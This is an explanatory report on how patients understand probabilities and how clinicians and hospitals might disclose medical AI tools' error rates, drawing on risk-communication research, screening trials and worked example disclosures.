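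Regulators and hospital auditors are best placed to decide whether a tool is good enough to use, while consent law is better suited to disclosing known errors that could change a particular patient's choice. But consent law depends on what the doctor knows or should know, so it does little for patients if the hospital or developer doesn't share the tool's results for patient subgroups. A statute requiring them to give doctors those results would probably help patients more than another law requiring doctors to tell patients they use AI.

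## How well do patients understand probabilities and uncertainty?

A patient who misunderstands an AI tool's error rate may refuse care that would help her or accept a recommendation she should have questioned.

Most research on how people understand medical probabilities concerns drug side effects and screening tests, and two groups have reviewed it. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) collaboration sets standards for decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help patients choose between options. The Making Numbers Meaningful project collected 316 papers, published through 2020, that compared ways of presenting health probabilities to the public. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared 35 IPDAS recommendations with the project's results and found nothing that contradicted them, though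 the evidence for many was incomplete.

### Numerical skills

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use mathematical concepts. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 19 percent of adults in 23 countries are at or below level 1 on its numeracy scale. These adults can count, sort and do basic arithmetic, but little more. People with low numeracy tend to overestimate risks, and their mood affects their judgments more than it affects other people's. Numeracy seems to improve decisions mainly for people who are confident in using it.

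Physicians are generally better with numbers than the public, but Bonner and colleagues conclude from a few small studies that a substantial proportion of physicians also lack numerical skills. A doctor may therefore misunderstand an AI tool's error rate before trying to explain it to a patient.

Many people can't repeat a probability they have just read. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials in which people read short leaflets about a drug and then estimated how likely its side effects were. When the leaflets gave numbers, 9 to 50 percent of readers gave the correct figure. Some of the others may have understood the number but thought their own risk was above average.

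### Words such as "rare"

Describing risks in words instead of numbers can lead patients to overestimate them. In 1998, the European Commission recommended standard terms for drug leaflets, in which "common" means a chance of 1 to 10 percent and "rare" means 0.01 to 0.1 percent. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, people who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability to be about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the gap was about 10 points. People who read words were also less willing to take the drug.

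*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* gives average estimates from 120 patients who were taking statins.

| Word | Intended meaning | Estimate after reading the word | Estimate after reading the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1–10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Other words may be no better. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which participants gave the lowest probabilities to "rarely" (7.5 percent) and "almost never" (9.9 percent). If a doctor says the AI is "almost never" wrong, the prostate patient may think it is wrong about one time in ten.

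The ten trials all came from two British research groups. Almost all of them asked people to imagine taking a drug, and most concerned fairly small risks. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which expressing probabilities in words made low ones seem higher and high ones seem lower. If a tool misses a quarter of cases, it is therefore hard to predict how a patient would interpret a word describing that error rate.

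Leaving out probabilities may not reassure patients. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* reports an experiment about treatment after breast cancer. Women who received no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment at 7.34 on average, compared with 6.44 for women who saw the probability in a picture. The format had no significant effect on which treatment they said they would choose.

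Bonner and colleagues think patients should be able to get the numbers but are less sure that a number should always come first. Some patients may get more from a plain statement that a risk is high. In one study, less numerate people made better use of figures about the quality of care when the figures came with labels such as "poor" or "excellent". Labels can also sway people. Calling a test result "abnormal" changed their intentions more than the number alone did. Still, few patients know whether a sensitivity of 90 percent is good for an AI tool. Hearing how many cases doctors miss without the tool might help them judge that figure without a label.

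### What does a positive result mean?

Many AI tools either raise an alarm or give an all-clear, and the patient needs to know how likely that result is to be correct. Even doctors struggle to work this out from the usual statistics. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians about a positive screening test for colon cancer. The physicians knew that 0.3 percent of people had the disease, that the test detected 50 percent of cases, and that it gave a false alarm for 3 percent of people without cancer. Their estimates of the chance that the patient had cancer ranged from 1 to 99 percent. The correct answer is about 5 percent:

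(0.003 × 0.50) ÷ (0.003 × 0.50 + 0.997 × 0.03) ≈ 0.048

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave another 24 physicians the same facts as natural frequencies, which state probabilities as counts of people, and 16 of them found the answer. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have colon cancer, and 15 of these test positive. Of the other 9,970, about 300 also test positive. So 15 of the roughly 315 people who test positive have cancer, or about 1 in 20. Natural frequencies make the problem easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so the physicians only have to add and divide.

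Training helps too. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, only 21 percent of 160 gynecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from the usual probabilities. After learning to translate them into natural frequencies, 87 percent could.

Without training, most people get Bayesian inference problems wrong, whether the problems use natural frequencies or ordinary probabilities. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24 percent of participants solved the problems with natural frequencies and 4 percent with ordinary probabilities. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a more recent randomized trial with 329 medical and psychology students, in which 36.2 percent answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6 percent with odds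 and likelihood ratios, another way of expressing a test's accuracy. The format made no significant difference among the psychology students.

A patient who is told the sensitivity and specificity of the tool in the earlier screening example will therefore probably not realize that only about 10 percent of its alarms are correct. Most patients would be unable to work this out even from natural frequencies. Bonner and colleagues advise developers of decision aids to do the arithmetic for the reader.

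Natural frequencies help mainly when people have to combine several probabilities. For a single risk, Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that percentages and counts out of 100 or 1,000 give similar impressions of its size.

People can also misunderstand a percentage if they don't know whom or what it refers to. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems. She may think this means 30–50% of her own sexual encounters, when it means 30–50% of patients. "The AI is wrong 10 percent of the time" is unclear in the same way, because it could refer to everyone the tool screens, the people it flags or the people who have the disease.

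### Comparing risks

A patient deciding whether to rely on an AI tool may need to compare its errors with a doctor's, or its errors in her own group with its errors overall. The table shows how probability format affects such judgments. It also gives the strength of the evidence, as rated by Ancker and colleagues and by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*.

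| Choice of format | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 10" instead of "10 in 100" or "10%" | The event seems more likely | Strong |
| Relative instead of absolute differences | Treatment seems more effective | Strong |
| Graphics showing only the people affected, not everyone at risk | Treatment seems more effective | Strong |
| Chance of success instead of chance of failure | Success seems more likely | Strong |
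| Chance of disease instead of chance of staying healthy | Disease seems more likely | Moderate |
| A range instead of a single figure | Unclear | Insufficient |

Ancker, Benda and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match (*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, 2025). Suppose a doctor says that a tool misses 1 in 10 cases overall but 1 in 4 in the patient's own group. The patient may think 1 in 10 is the higher risk because 10 is more than 4. She could more easily compare 10 in 100 with 25 in 100.

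**Relative risks.** In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100 percent. The absolute increase was 0.014 percent, or about 1 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions, according to Büchter and colleagues.

Similar figures could make an AI tool look better than it is. In the earlier example, doctors working alone missed 20 of the 100 people with the disease, and doctors with the AI missed 15. A hospital could truthfully advertise 25 percent fewer missed cases. It could also say that the tool prevents 5 misses for every 10,000 people screened, which sounds much less impressive. Trevena, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Current challenges when using numbers in patient decision aids*, recommend absolute figures and cite a review of US guidelines on cancer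 screening and prevention. Many of those guidelines gave benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, which made the benefits seem larger.

**Framing.** People are more likely to choose a therapy if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive with it than if they hear that 10 percent die. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong, though it comes from only three findings about what people say they would do. A doctor will probably give a better impression of a tool by saying that it finds 90 percent of cancers than by saying that it misses 10 percent.

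An icon array is a grid of symbols, such as 100 small figures, with those representing affected people in a different color. Trevena and colleagues report that such pictures can reduce the influence of framing and anecdotes and help people work out what a positive test means. The effects are usually small to moderate, and people with poor graph-reading skills may benefit less.

In one trial, a decision aid about mammograms used icon arrays and told women that screening would detect a harmless cancer in 19 of every 1,000 women over 20 years. Women who received this estimate understood such overdetection better than women whose decision aid left it out. This shows that people can learn a difficult idea about screening, but the comparison doesn't show whether pictures teach it better than numbers.

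Most of the ratings in the table describe how likely or effective something seems, not whether people understand it. No particular feeling about a 10 percent risk is correct, so the evidence is clearer that a doctor's choice of format can influence patients than it is about which format leaves the right impression. Tests with correct answers give firmer guidance. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate the difference between two probabilities.

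These findings have helped developers make better decision aids. Bonner and colleagues cite a 2017 Cochrane review of 105 studies with 31,043 people, which found that decision aids can improve patients' knowledge and help them feel better informed. But an aid usually explains several options at length, so these results don't show that a sentence about AI error rates would have the same effect.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

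Suppose a man has a 9 percent risk of developing a certain cancer. Even if this figure is exactly right, he can't know whether he will be one of the 9 in every 100 who develop it, because that depends on chance. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the 9 percent itself. If researchers studied too few people, or people unlike him, his true risk might be anywhere from 5 to 13 percent. More data could reduce the ambiguity without telling him whether he will develop the cancer.

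Ambiguity is common with AI tools. In the earlier local audit example, the tool's true miss rate for one group could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 percent.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* distinguishes between imprecise estimates, conflict among experts and a lack of information. A patient could face all three with an AI recommendation. The tool's error rate may be known only within a wide range, her doctor may disagree with the recommendation, or nobody may have tested the tool on people like her. Evidence about how well patients understand ranges doesn't necessarily apply to disagreement or missing data.

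Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, studied the effects of giving risk estimates as ranges in two online experiments. Adults aged 40 and over imagined receiving a personal estimate of their risk of colorectal cancer. In the first experiment, with 240 people, they saw either a single figure or a confidence interval, presented as text or as a picture. Expressing uncertainty made people more worried about cancer and reduced the effect of learning how their risk compared with other people's. Responses depended on the format and on the participant's personality.

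A patient has some reason to worry more if the evidence about her is thin. Bonner and colleagues are more concerned that ambiguity may bias people against an option, and they advise caution about presenting ranges. This bias could easily arise with AI. A hospital may have measured a program's miss rate as 8 to 13 percent but never measured its radiologists' miss rates. If the doctor tells the patient only the program's range, the radiologist may seem safer, although the patient knows even less about the radiologist's accuracy.

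Education also seems to affect how people react to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups that discussed a graph of how much mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer. A confidence interval confused women in the less educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more educated groups accepted it more readily and generally thought patients should see it.

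*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises against always telling patients how uncertain a model's estimate is, partly because even a single figure can be hard to explain. This is sensible when the uncertainty wouldn't affect the choice. But the prostate patient might choose surgery if the AI's recommendation had a 5 percent chance of being wrong and surveillance if the chance were 40 percent. If the evidence is consistent with both figures, he needs to know that.

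### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Doctors may keep quiet about uncertainty because they fear losing patients' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust among readers of news-style reports. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Higher scores in the table mean more trust.

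| | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat significantly reduced trust in both the number and the writers, while the range had no significant effect on either. In a second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in the writers.

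In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested how giving a range with COVID-19 statistics affected trust among 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in its source.

The caveat may have done more damage because it didn't tell readers how far off the number could be. The second experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since neither milder wording ("slightly higher or lower") nor a range half as wide made the number seem significantly more certain. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. Similarly, a patient told that an AI tool's sensitivity is between 53 and 89 percent might not realize how imprecise that estimate is.

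Han and colleagues' results are compatible with these findings because people can become more worried about cancer without trusting the estimate less. A range around one's own risk is also more personal than a range around the number of tigers in India. Neither set of experiments involved real patients with doctors they knew. Ancker and colleagues judge that there is insufficient evidence on whether showing uncertainty affects trust in health information.

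Even so, the results are a reason to doubt the most common kind of AI warning, a verbal caveat with no number, such as "AI can make mistakes." If patients react as the newsreaders did, this kind of warning will reduce their trust in the doctor more than a numerical range would, while giving them less information. Leaving uncertainty out may also be risky. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* tested this in an online trial about COVID-19 vaccines.

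### Accuracy figures for AI

People respond to figures about AI errors. Mock jurors did so when they learned how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong, and participants in the smartwatch experiment did so when choosing between apps. But neither result shows that people understood the figures.

The jurors' reaction may even have been a misunderstanding. A tool's all-clears can nearly always be right simply because few people have the disease. All of these statements are true of the tool in the earlier screening example:

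- It is right about 92 percent of the people it screens.
- It finds 90 percent of the people who have the disease.
- Its all-clears are right 99.9 percent of the time.
- Its alarms are wrong about 90 percent of the time.

A hospital wanting to reassure patients could cite the figure for all-clears, while a patient's lawyer could cite the one for alarms. Research on framing suggests that people would form very different opinions of the tool depending on which figure they saw, and research on natural frequencies suggests that few could work out one figure from the others.

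Some older findings should apply to AI with little change. Working out how likely a positive result is to be correct takes the same arithmetic whether the result came from a laboratory test or a neural network, so people should find it just as hard. There is no obvious reason why "rare" would be a clearer word for software errors than for side effects, or why relative risks would mislead people less.

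Less is known about how serious a given error rate will seem when AI makes the errors. People in the advertisement experiments thought less of doctors who used AI even for paperwork, so they might find a 10 percent miss rate more alarming in a program than in a radiologist. Others might expect software to be nearly perfect and disbelieve the figure. Studies of drug leaflets can't resolve this, because they didn't vary who or what made the error.

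If an AI reports that it is 90 percent confident that a man's cancer is dangerous, but it is poorly calibrated for men like him, he can understand what 90 percent means and still have the wrong idea of his risk. Presenting the number as an icon array or a natural frequency wouldn't help, because the number itself is wrong.

### What patients remember

Patients often forget or misremember what they learn about their risks, even when AI isn't involved. *Familial breast cancer* followed up women who had been referred to a clinic because of their family history. About three months after learning their risk by letter or in an interview, they seemed very uncertain of it, at least when asked for a number. The clinic had avoided the term "low risk", but some women still came to believe their risk might be lower than the general population's. Others couldn't accept that it was too low to justify special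 screening.

These women had attended a risk-assessment clinic. A surgical patient who hears one sentence about AI among the details of an operation will probably remember less. Presentation may help a little. Ancker and colleagues describe a large study in which people recalled a cancer risk best when it was given as a whole number, and less well with each added decimal place. But Benda and colleagues mention a study in which recall was very poor after a month, whatever the format.

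A patient who later forgets a number may still have understood it when he made his decision. The prostate patient might weigh the AI's error rate carefully, choose surgery, and forget the figure by the time he recovers. Poor recall is a bigger problem in court. If he sues two years later and testifies that his doctor never told him how often the AI was wrong, he may sincerely believe this even if she did tell him.

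## How should a disclosure about AI be designed?

A doctor may have only a minute or two to tell a patient about an AI tool, and the patient may soon forget the details, so the disclosure should focus on facts that could affect the patient's decision. No published trial seems to have tested whether telling patients about a tool's errors helps them decide, so any design has to rely on research about similar kinds of communication and some guesswork.

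### When to disclose, and who should do it

Patients should learn about the AI before the decision it affects. The prostate patient needs to hear about it before he chooses surgery, while he can still see another doctor. A screening patient needs to hear about it before her scan if she could have the scan read without AI. One participant in the focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know before seeing the doctor, to have time to think.

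The hospital can give the general notice, for example in an appointment letter, because the same wording suits everyone. Facts about the particular patient should come from her clinician, who knows her history and can discuss her options. But the hospital should supply the figures, since many doctors would struggle to work them out.

NHS Grampian in Scotland divided the work in roughly this way when it tried out AI in breast screening in 2023, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Women received an invitation letter about the study, an information sheet, answers to common questions and instructions for opting out. At least two people read each mammogram as usual, and the AI then checked for cancers they had missed. If senior readers recalled a woman because of the AI, a clinician told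 her that the AI had found an area that needed another look. Of the 55 women recalled this way, 11 had cancer, so a clinician could now add that about four in five such women do not have cancer.

The Grampian study also shows that advance notice can be wrong. A computer error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. A woman who has received a letter about AI may assume that it checked her scan, so her results should state whether it did.

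A hospital could use a chatbot to give the explanation, but patients might be less satisfied than if they thought it came from a doctor. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomized UK experiment in which 87.6 percent of participants judged consent obtained with AI support to be valid, but only 59.5 percent were satisfied with it. More than 93 percent were satisfied when they believed the same exchange had come from a junior doctor or surgeon.

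### What should it contain?

A patient needs to know what the AI does, how often her care is likely to go wrong with and without it, and whether it works less well for people like her. The doctor should also tell her what nobody has measured, who is responsible for her care, and what she can choose instead.

Explaining the AI's role can prevent needless worry. For *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 patients, one of whom had worn a heart monitor for ten days. His clinicians told him to press a button whenever he felt an irregular heartbeat. They didn't tell him that an algorithm was checking every beat, and he worried that he would miss an important one.

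Figures comparing care with and without the AI are the most useful part of a disclosure, but few tools have them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report that only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI medical devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

Breast screening is an exception. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with detection figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

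| Out of 10,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening | about 16 | about 18 |
| Healthy women with a false alarm | about 150 | about 150 |

The difference in cancers that appeared later could easily be due to chance. Even so, a screening service that uses the same program in the same way could put this table in its invitation letter almost unchanged.

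The service would have to keep the table up to date, because developers change their tools. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 of one mammography program gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Written information should therefore give the version that researchers tested and the date, though a doctor needn't read these aloud.

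### A poor disclosure and a better one

Suppose a woman over 70 is about to have a scan at a hospital that uses the screening tool from the earlier example. People over 70 are the group in which the tool finds only 75 percent of cases. A poor disclosure might be:

> AI may be used; it is 90% accurate.

A better one needs a few more assumptions. Suppose that 1 percent of people over 70 have the disease, as in the population as a whole, and that a large study at other hospitals has confirmed the miss rates in the example. Doctors call back 150 healthy people in every 10,000 with or without the AI, a rate borrowed from MASAI. A reading without the AI takes three weeks longer. Her doctor could then tell her:

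> An AI program will help read your scan by marking areas that may be diseased. Dr. Lee will look at the whole scan, decide whether you need more tests, and take responsibility for the result. Out of 10,000 people over 70, about 100 have this disease. Doctors using the AI find 75 of them and miss 25. Doctors working without it find 80 and miss 20. With or without the AI, doctors also call back about 150 healthy people for more tests. The AI helps doctors find more disease in younger patients, but not in people over 70. These figures come from other hospitals, and we have not yet checked them here. You can ask for a reading without the AI, but your result would take about three weeks longer.

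| Line | What changed, and why |
|---|---|
| 1 | "May be used" becomes a definite statement of what the AI will do with this scan. |
| 2 | The patient learns who makes the decision and whom to ask about it. |
| 3 | The 90 percent was the AI's overall sensitivity, which she could mistake for the chance that her result is right. The new figures describe doctors with and without the AI. All are counts out of the same 10,000 people, and they include both finds and misses so that neither framing dominates. |
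| 4 | The 90 percent left out false alarms. |
| 5 | She learns that the AI's usual benefit doesn't extend to her age group. |
| 6 | A specific gap in the evidence replaces the false certainty of a single figure. |
| 7 | She learns that she has a choice and what it would cost her. |

The better version takes about a minute to say. A printed copy could use an icon array to show the same figures, and she could take it home in case she forgets them.

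The difference between 25 and 20 misses is only 5 in 10,000, so the patient might reasonably accept the AI to avoid the wait. If her symptoms gave her a 10 percent chance of having the disease, and the miss rates stayed the same, the difference would be 50 in 10,000. The doctor should use figures for patients with a similar chance of disease, or the patient may treat a serious difference as trivial.

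For a patient under 70, line 3 would give about 13 misses with the AI and 20 without it, so waiting three weeks for a reading without the AI would make little sense. The hospital's overall figures, 15 and 20, would mislead both patients, but especially the older one, who would think the AI made a miss less likely.

The older woman needs a different number if Dr. Lee calls her back. Out of 10,000 people over 70, doctors using the AI call back 75 who have the disease and 150 who do not. Dr. Lee could tell her that about 33 of every 100 people over 70 who are called back have the disease.

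### When nobody has the figures

Most doctors don't have figures this good. Suppose the only evidence is the manufacturer's study, which included few people over 70. The doctor could say:

> An AI program will help read your scan. In the manufacturer's study, the AI found the disease in 90 out of 100 people who had it and missed it in 10. Very few of those people were over 70, so we don't know how well it works at your age. We also haven't measured how many cases our doctors miss, with the AI or without it. Dr. Lee will read the whole scan and is responsible for the result. You can ask for a reading without the AI, which would take about three weeks longer.

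The doctor shouldn't estimate a miss rate for people over 70, because the patient couldn't tell that it was a guess. She should mention that nobody has measured the doctors' own misses either, so that a human reading doesn't seem safer by default.

Language models need another approach because they often have no stable error rate to disclose. Even an update to the model can change its answers, as Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Suppose the prostate patient's doctor had put his records into such a model, using a version that her hospital had approved. She could tell him:

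> I also asked an AI program, similar to a chatbot, to review your records, and it recommended surgery. Nobody knows how often its advice is wrong for men like you. It might give a different answer if I asked again. I checked the facts it relied on against your records. I recommend surgery because your biopsy suggests the cancer is likely to spread. Surveillance is also a reasonable choice, and you can see another doctor before you decide.

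The sentence about the biopsy is the most important because it gives him a reason that he and another doctor can examine. A doctor who can't complete that sentence shouldn't recommend surgery, whatever she discloses about the AI. She also shouldn't pass on a probability that the language model generated without any basis.

She could ask the model the same question several times and tell him if the answers differ. Agreement is only weak reassurance, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

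### Fact labels and layers

Interviews by Koshmanova and colleagues showed that patients differ in how much they want to know. A layered disclosure gives everyone a short statement and lets interested patients read further.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a disclosure that they think would take 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician begins by saying in one sentence that an AI system will assist and a human remains responsible. The patient then gets a 30-second "AI Fact Label" covering the tool's purpose, its main limitations and any groups for which it may work less well, with a QR code that links to more detail. The clinician asks the patient to explain the AI's role and limits in her own words, and offers a review by humans alone.

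The order is sensible, but the proposal has some weaknesses. The phrase "a human" doesn't identify anyone the patient could ask. One example sentence gives a tool's accuracy as 97 percent and adds that it may be less reliable for people over 75, which leaves an older patient with a precise figure that doesn't apply to her. The suggested target for clinics is a median trust rating of at least 4 out of 5, which a clinic with a bad tool could meet by making patients trust the tool too much.

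Li and colleagues have not tested their proposal on patients. Yoo and colleagues came closer to such a test by showing 18 patients a phone-based label with eight screens. One of the two sample tools was a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm, and its label described the app's predictions as correct "84 out of 100 times". Another screen covered limitations, such as the lack of real-world testing. Most participants liked the labels, and several valued the honesty of the limitations screen. Four wanted to know what false positives and false negatives would mean for them. Two would have preferred to hear the information from a clinician, and one of these two thought the label was too much to read.

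In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 of 42 patients thought labels would be necessary if their care involved AI. Others worried that labels would confuse people, as nutrition labels do, or make the technology seem simpler than it is. *From assistance to autonomy* describes a webcast that the US FDA convened in January 2026, where researchers presented label prototypes and 12 core elements that patients need to hear about.

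Twelve elements would be too many for a conversation, so it matters which ones go in the first layer. Yoo and colleagues' prototype put sensitivity behind a "read more" button, which is risky because a patient who never presses it won't learn how many cases the tool misses. The first layer should include how many cases are missed with and without the AI, and any known weakness for the patient's group. The version number and study design can go behind the QR code.

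The largest test of such labels is the smartwatch experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The 340 participants chose between pairs of labels and also rated four labels each, one at a time. In 84 percent of these ratings, they agreed that the label was easy to understand. But Zhu and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood the labels, and people often think they understand a number when they don't.

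### Teach-back

In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to restate what she heard, then corrects any mistakes. Teach-back has better evidence behind it than fact labels do, but none of that evidence concerns disclosures about AI.

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* reports that 49.0 percent of emergency department patients who had an ordinary discharge conversation had a gap in their understanding of at least one topic, such as their diagnosis or when to come back. With teach-back, only 11.9 percent did. Some of that difference may have come from asking patients about things they had just repeated aloud. At a later follow-up, the difference was smaller but still substantial, with gaps in understanding among 53.1 percent of patients who had the ordinary conversation and 34.1 percent of those who had teach-back.

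Results from surgery are similar. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which all three interventions that tested patients or used teach-back during a discussion improved comprehension. They caution that a completed teach-back doesn't prove that a patient has the capacity to decide or is choosing freely.

The doctor might ask the woman over 70 to explain why someone her age might choose a reading without the AI. If she answers that the AI is 75 percent accurate, the doctor knows which part to explain again. A general question such as "Do you understand?" would probably get a yes.

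Few doctors routinely ask patients to explain back what they have been told. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17 percent of internal medicine residents did so for discharge plans.

### Notices in intake forms

Clinics often disclose their use of AI in the conditions or consent forms that patients agree to. Patients of Hoag, a US health care provider, agree to conditions stating that its clinic "may use" AI for tasks such as collecting symptoms, summarizing visits and drafting care plans. The conditions also state that the AI tools "do not independently diagnose medical conditions or determine treatment" and that a licensed provider makes all final clinical decisions. Kumar and Blaivas report that several US health systems have begun adding wording about AI to their consent forms for imaging.

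A notice like this may accurately describe the software, but it can't tell a patient whether AI affected a particular recommendation, and many patients won't read it. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study in an emergency department in which only 53 percent of people who agreed to take part in research read the two-page consent form, most of them for less than a minute. They had already heard a spoken description, so they had less need to read the form than clinic patients, who may sign a stack of forms without any explanation.

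Some patients may never see the notice. Schmeltzer and Howard (2026), in *Brace For Expanding Scrutiny Of Dark Patterns In Healthcare*, describe news reports that clinics asked patients to acknowledge privacy notices they hadn't received, sometimes on signature pads, and made opting out difficult or impossible on the same screen. These allegations concern privacy notices, but a clinic could easily handle an AI notice the same way.

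Patients don't seem to want to give blanket consent. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of 54 patients about note-taking AI, 24 wanted to give consent each time and only 6 wanted to give it once for all future visits. An intake notice is adequate for background software and can invite patients to ask about other uses, but it shouldn't replace a conversation about an AI-generated recommendation.

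Longer forms aren't necessarily better. *Decoding Informed Consent* (Ramos, 2026) summarizes a study of consent documents from 114 clinical trials involving AI. In 58 percent of them, participants could not learn what type of AI the trial used or what it was for, and only 14 percent met the researchers' standards for length and readability. Those standards allowed almost 15,000 characters, about 22 times the length of the better disclosure above.

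### Opting out

Few patients opt out when a screening service lets them. In Grampian, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5 percent) opted out. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 43 women opted out of a study across 12 London sites, and that the study then analyzed the AI's performance on 9,266 cases.

These figures come from studies in which patients had little reason to refuse. In Grampian, every woman still had the usual human reading, and the AI could only add a further check. More women might opt out if the AI replaced one of the readers. Some women may also not have read the letter, so the 99.5 percent who didn't opt out did not necessarily make a considered choice.

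Li and colleagues want patients to be able to choose a human review "without penalty". A hospital can promise not to treat these patients worse, but it can't guarantee that a human review will be as good as one with AI. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading. Hospitals should tell patients who opt out about this difference, just as they should tell patients who accept the AI about its errors.

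Letting patients opt out would probably add little work for hospitals. De Vries and colleagues estimated that their main way of using the AI could reduce human readings by up to 31 percent. If 0.5 percent of women opted out, the service would keep almost all of that reduction. For tools that patients can't avoid, such as sepsis alerts, a hospital should say that there is no opt-out instead of offering one that staff can't honor.

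### Practical objections

Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried that mandatory disclosure would add to their administrative work. In the emergency department study, teach-back added an average of 1 minute and 39 seconds to a conversation of just over 3 minutes. That teach-back covered the whole discharge plan, so teach-back about one AI tool should be quicker. Even so, Li and colleagues' estimate of 60 to 90 seconds for the whole disclosure looks optimistic.

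Spending a minute on disclosure with each of the 17,421 women in the Grampian screening program would have taken about 290 hours. A letter makes more sense for screening, with a conversation for women who have questions or are called back. For the prostate patient, two or three minutes is a small part of the time his doctor already spends explaining the operation.

**Patients will be overwhelmed.** In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, participants rated labels as too mentally demanding 27 percent of the time. Of those who reported their education, 78 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, so the problem is probably worse in an ordinary clinic. Omitting the explanation of how the AI works would help more than omitting how often it misses a disease.

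Plain language helps only if it keeps the facts. Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study that used a language model to shorten the sentences in consent forms for liver surgery. The forms became easier to read by two measures, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower.

One objection to detailed disclosure is that patients will refuse useful tools. The strongest evidence for this concerns AI that takes notes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients in New York. After a brief description, 81.6 percent consented, but only 55.3 percent did after reading details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. Similarly, a review cited in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* found that people given more information and more time to think tended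 to be less likely to take part in clinical trials.

The New York patients who changed their minds weren't necessarily mistaken. Many didn't want a company to have recordings of their medical visits, and the brief description didn't mention this. The added details weren't about diagnostic errors. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, AI support didn't change how likely people said they were to follow medical advice, but they trusted clinicians less if they used AI for predictions.

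Pearce, Carter and colleagues warn in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that lower participation in screening could offset the benefits of AI. An easy way to opt out of the AI may reduce this danger, because a woman who distrusts it can refuse it and still have her mammogram, which is less harmful than refusing the scan.

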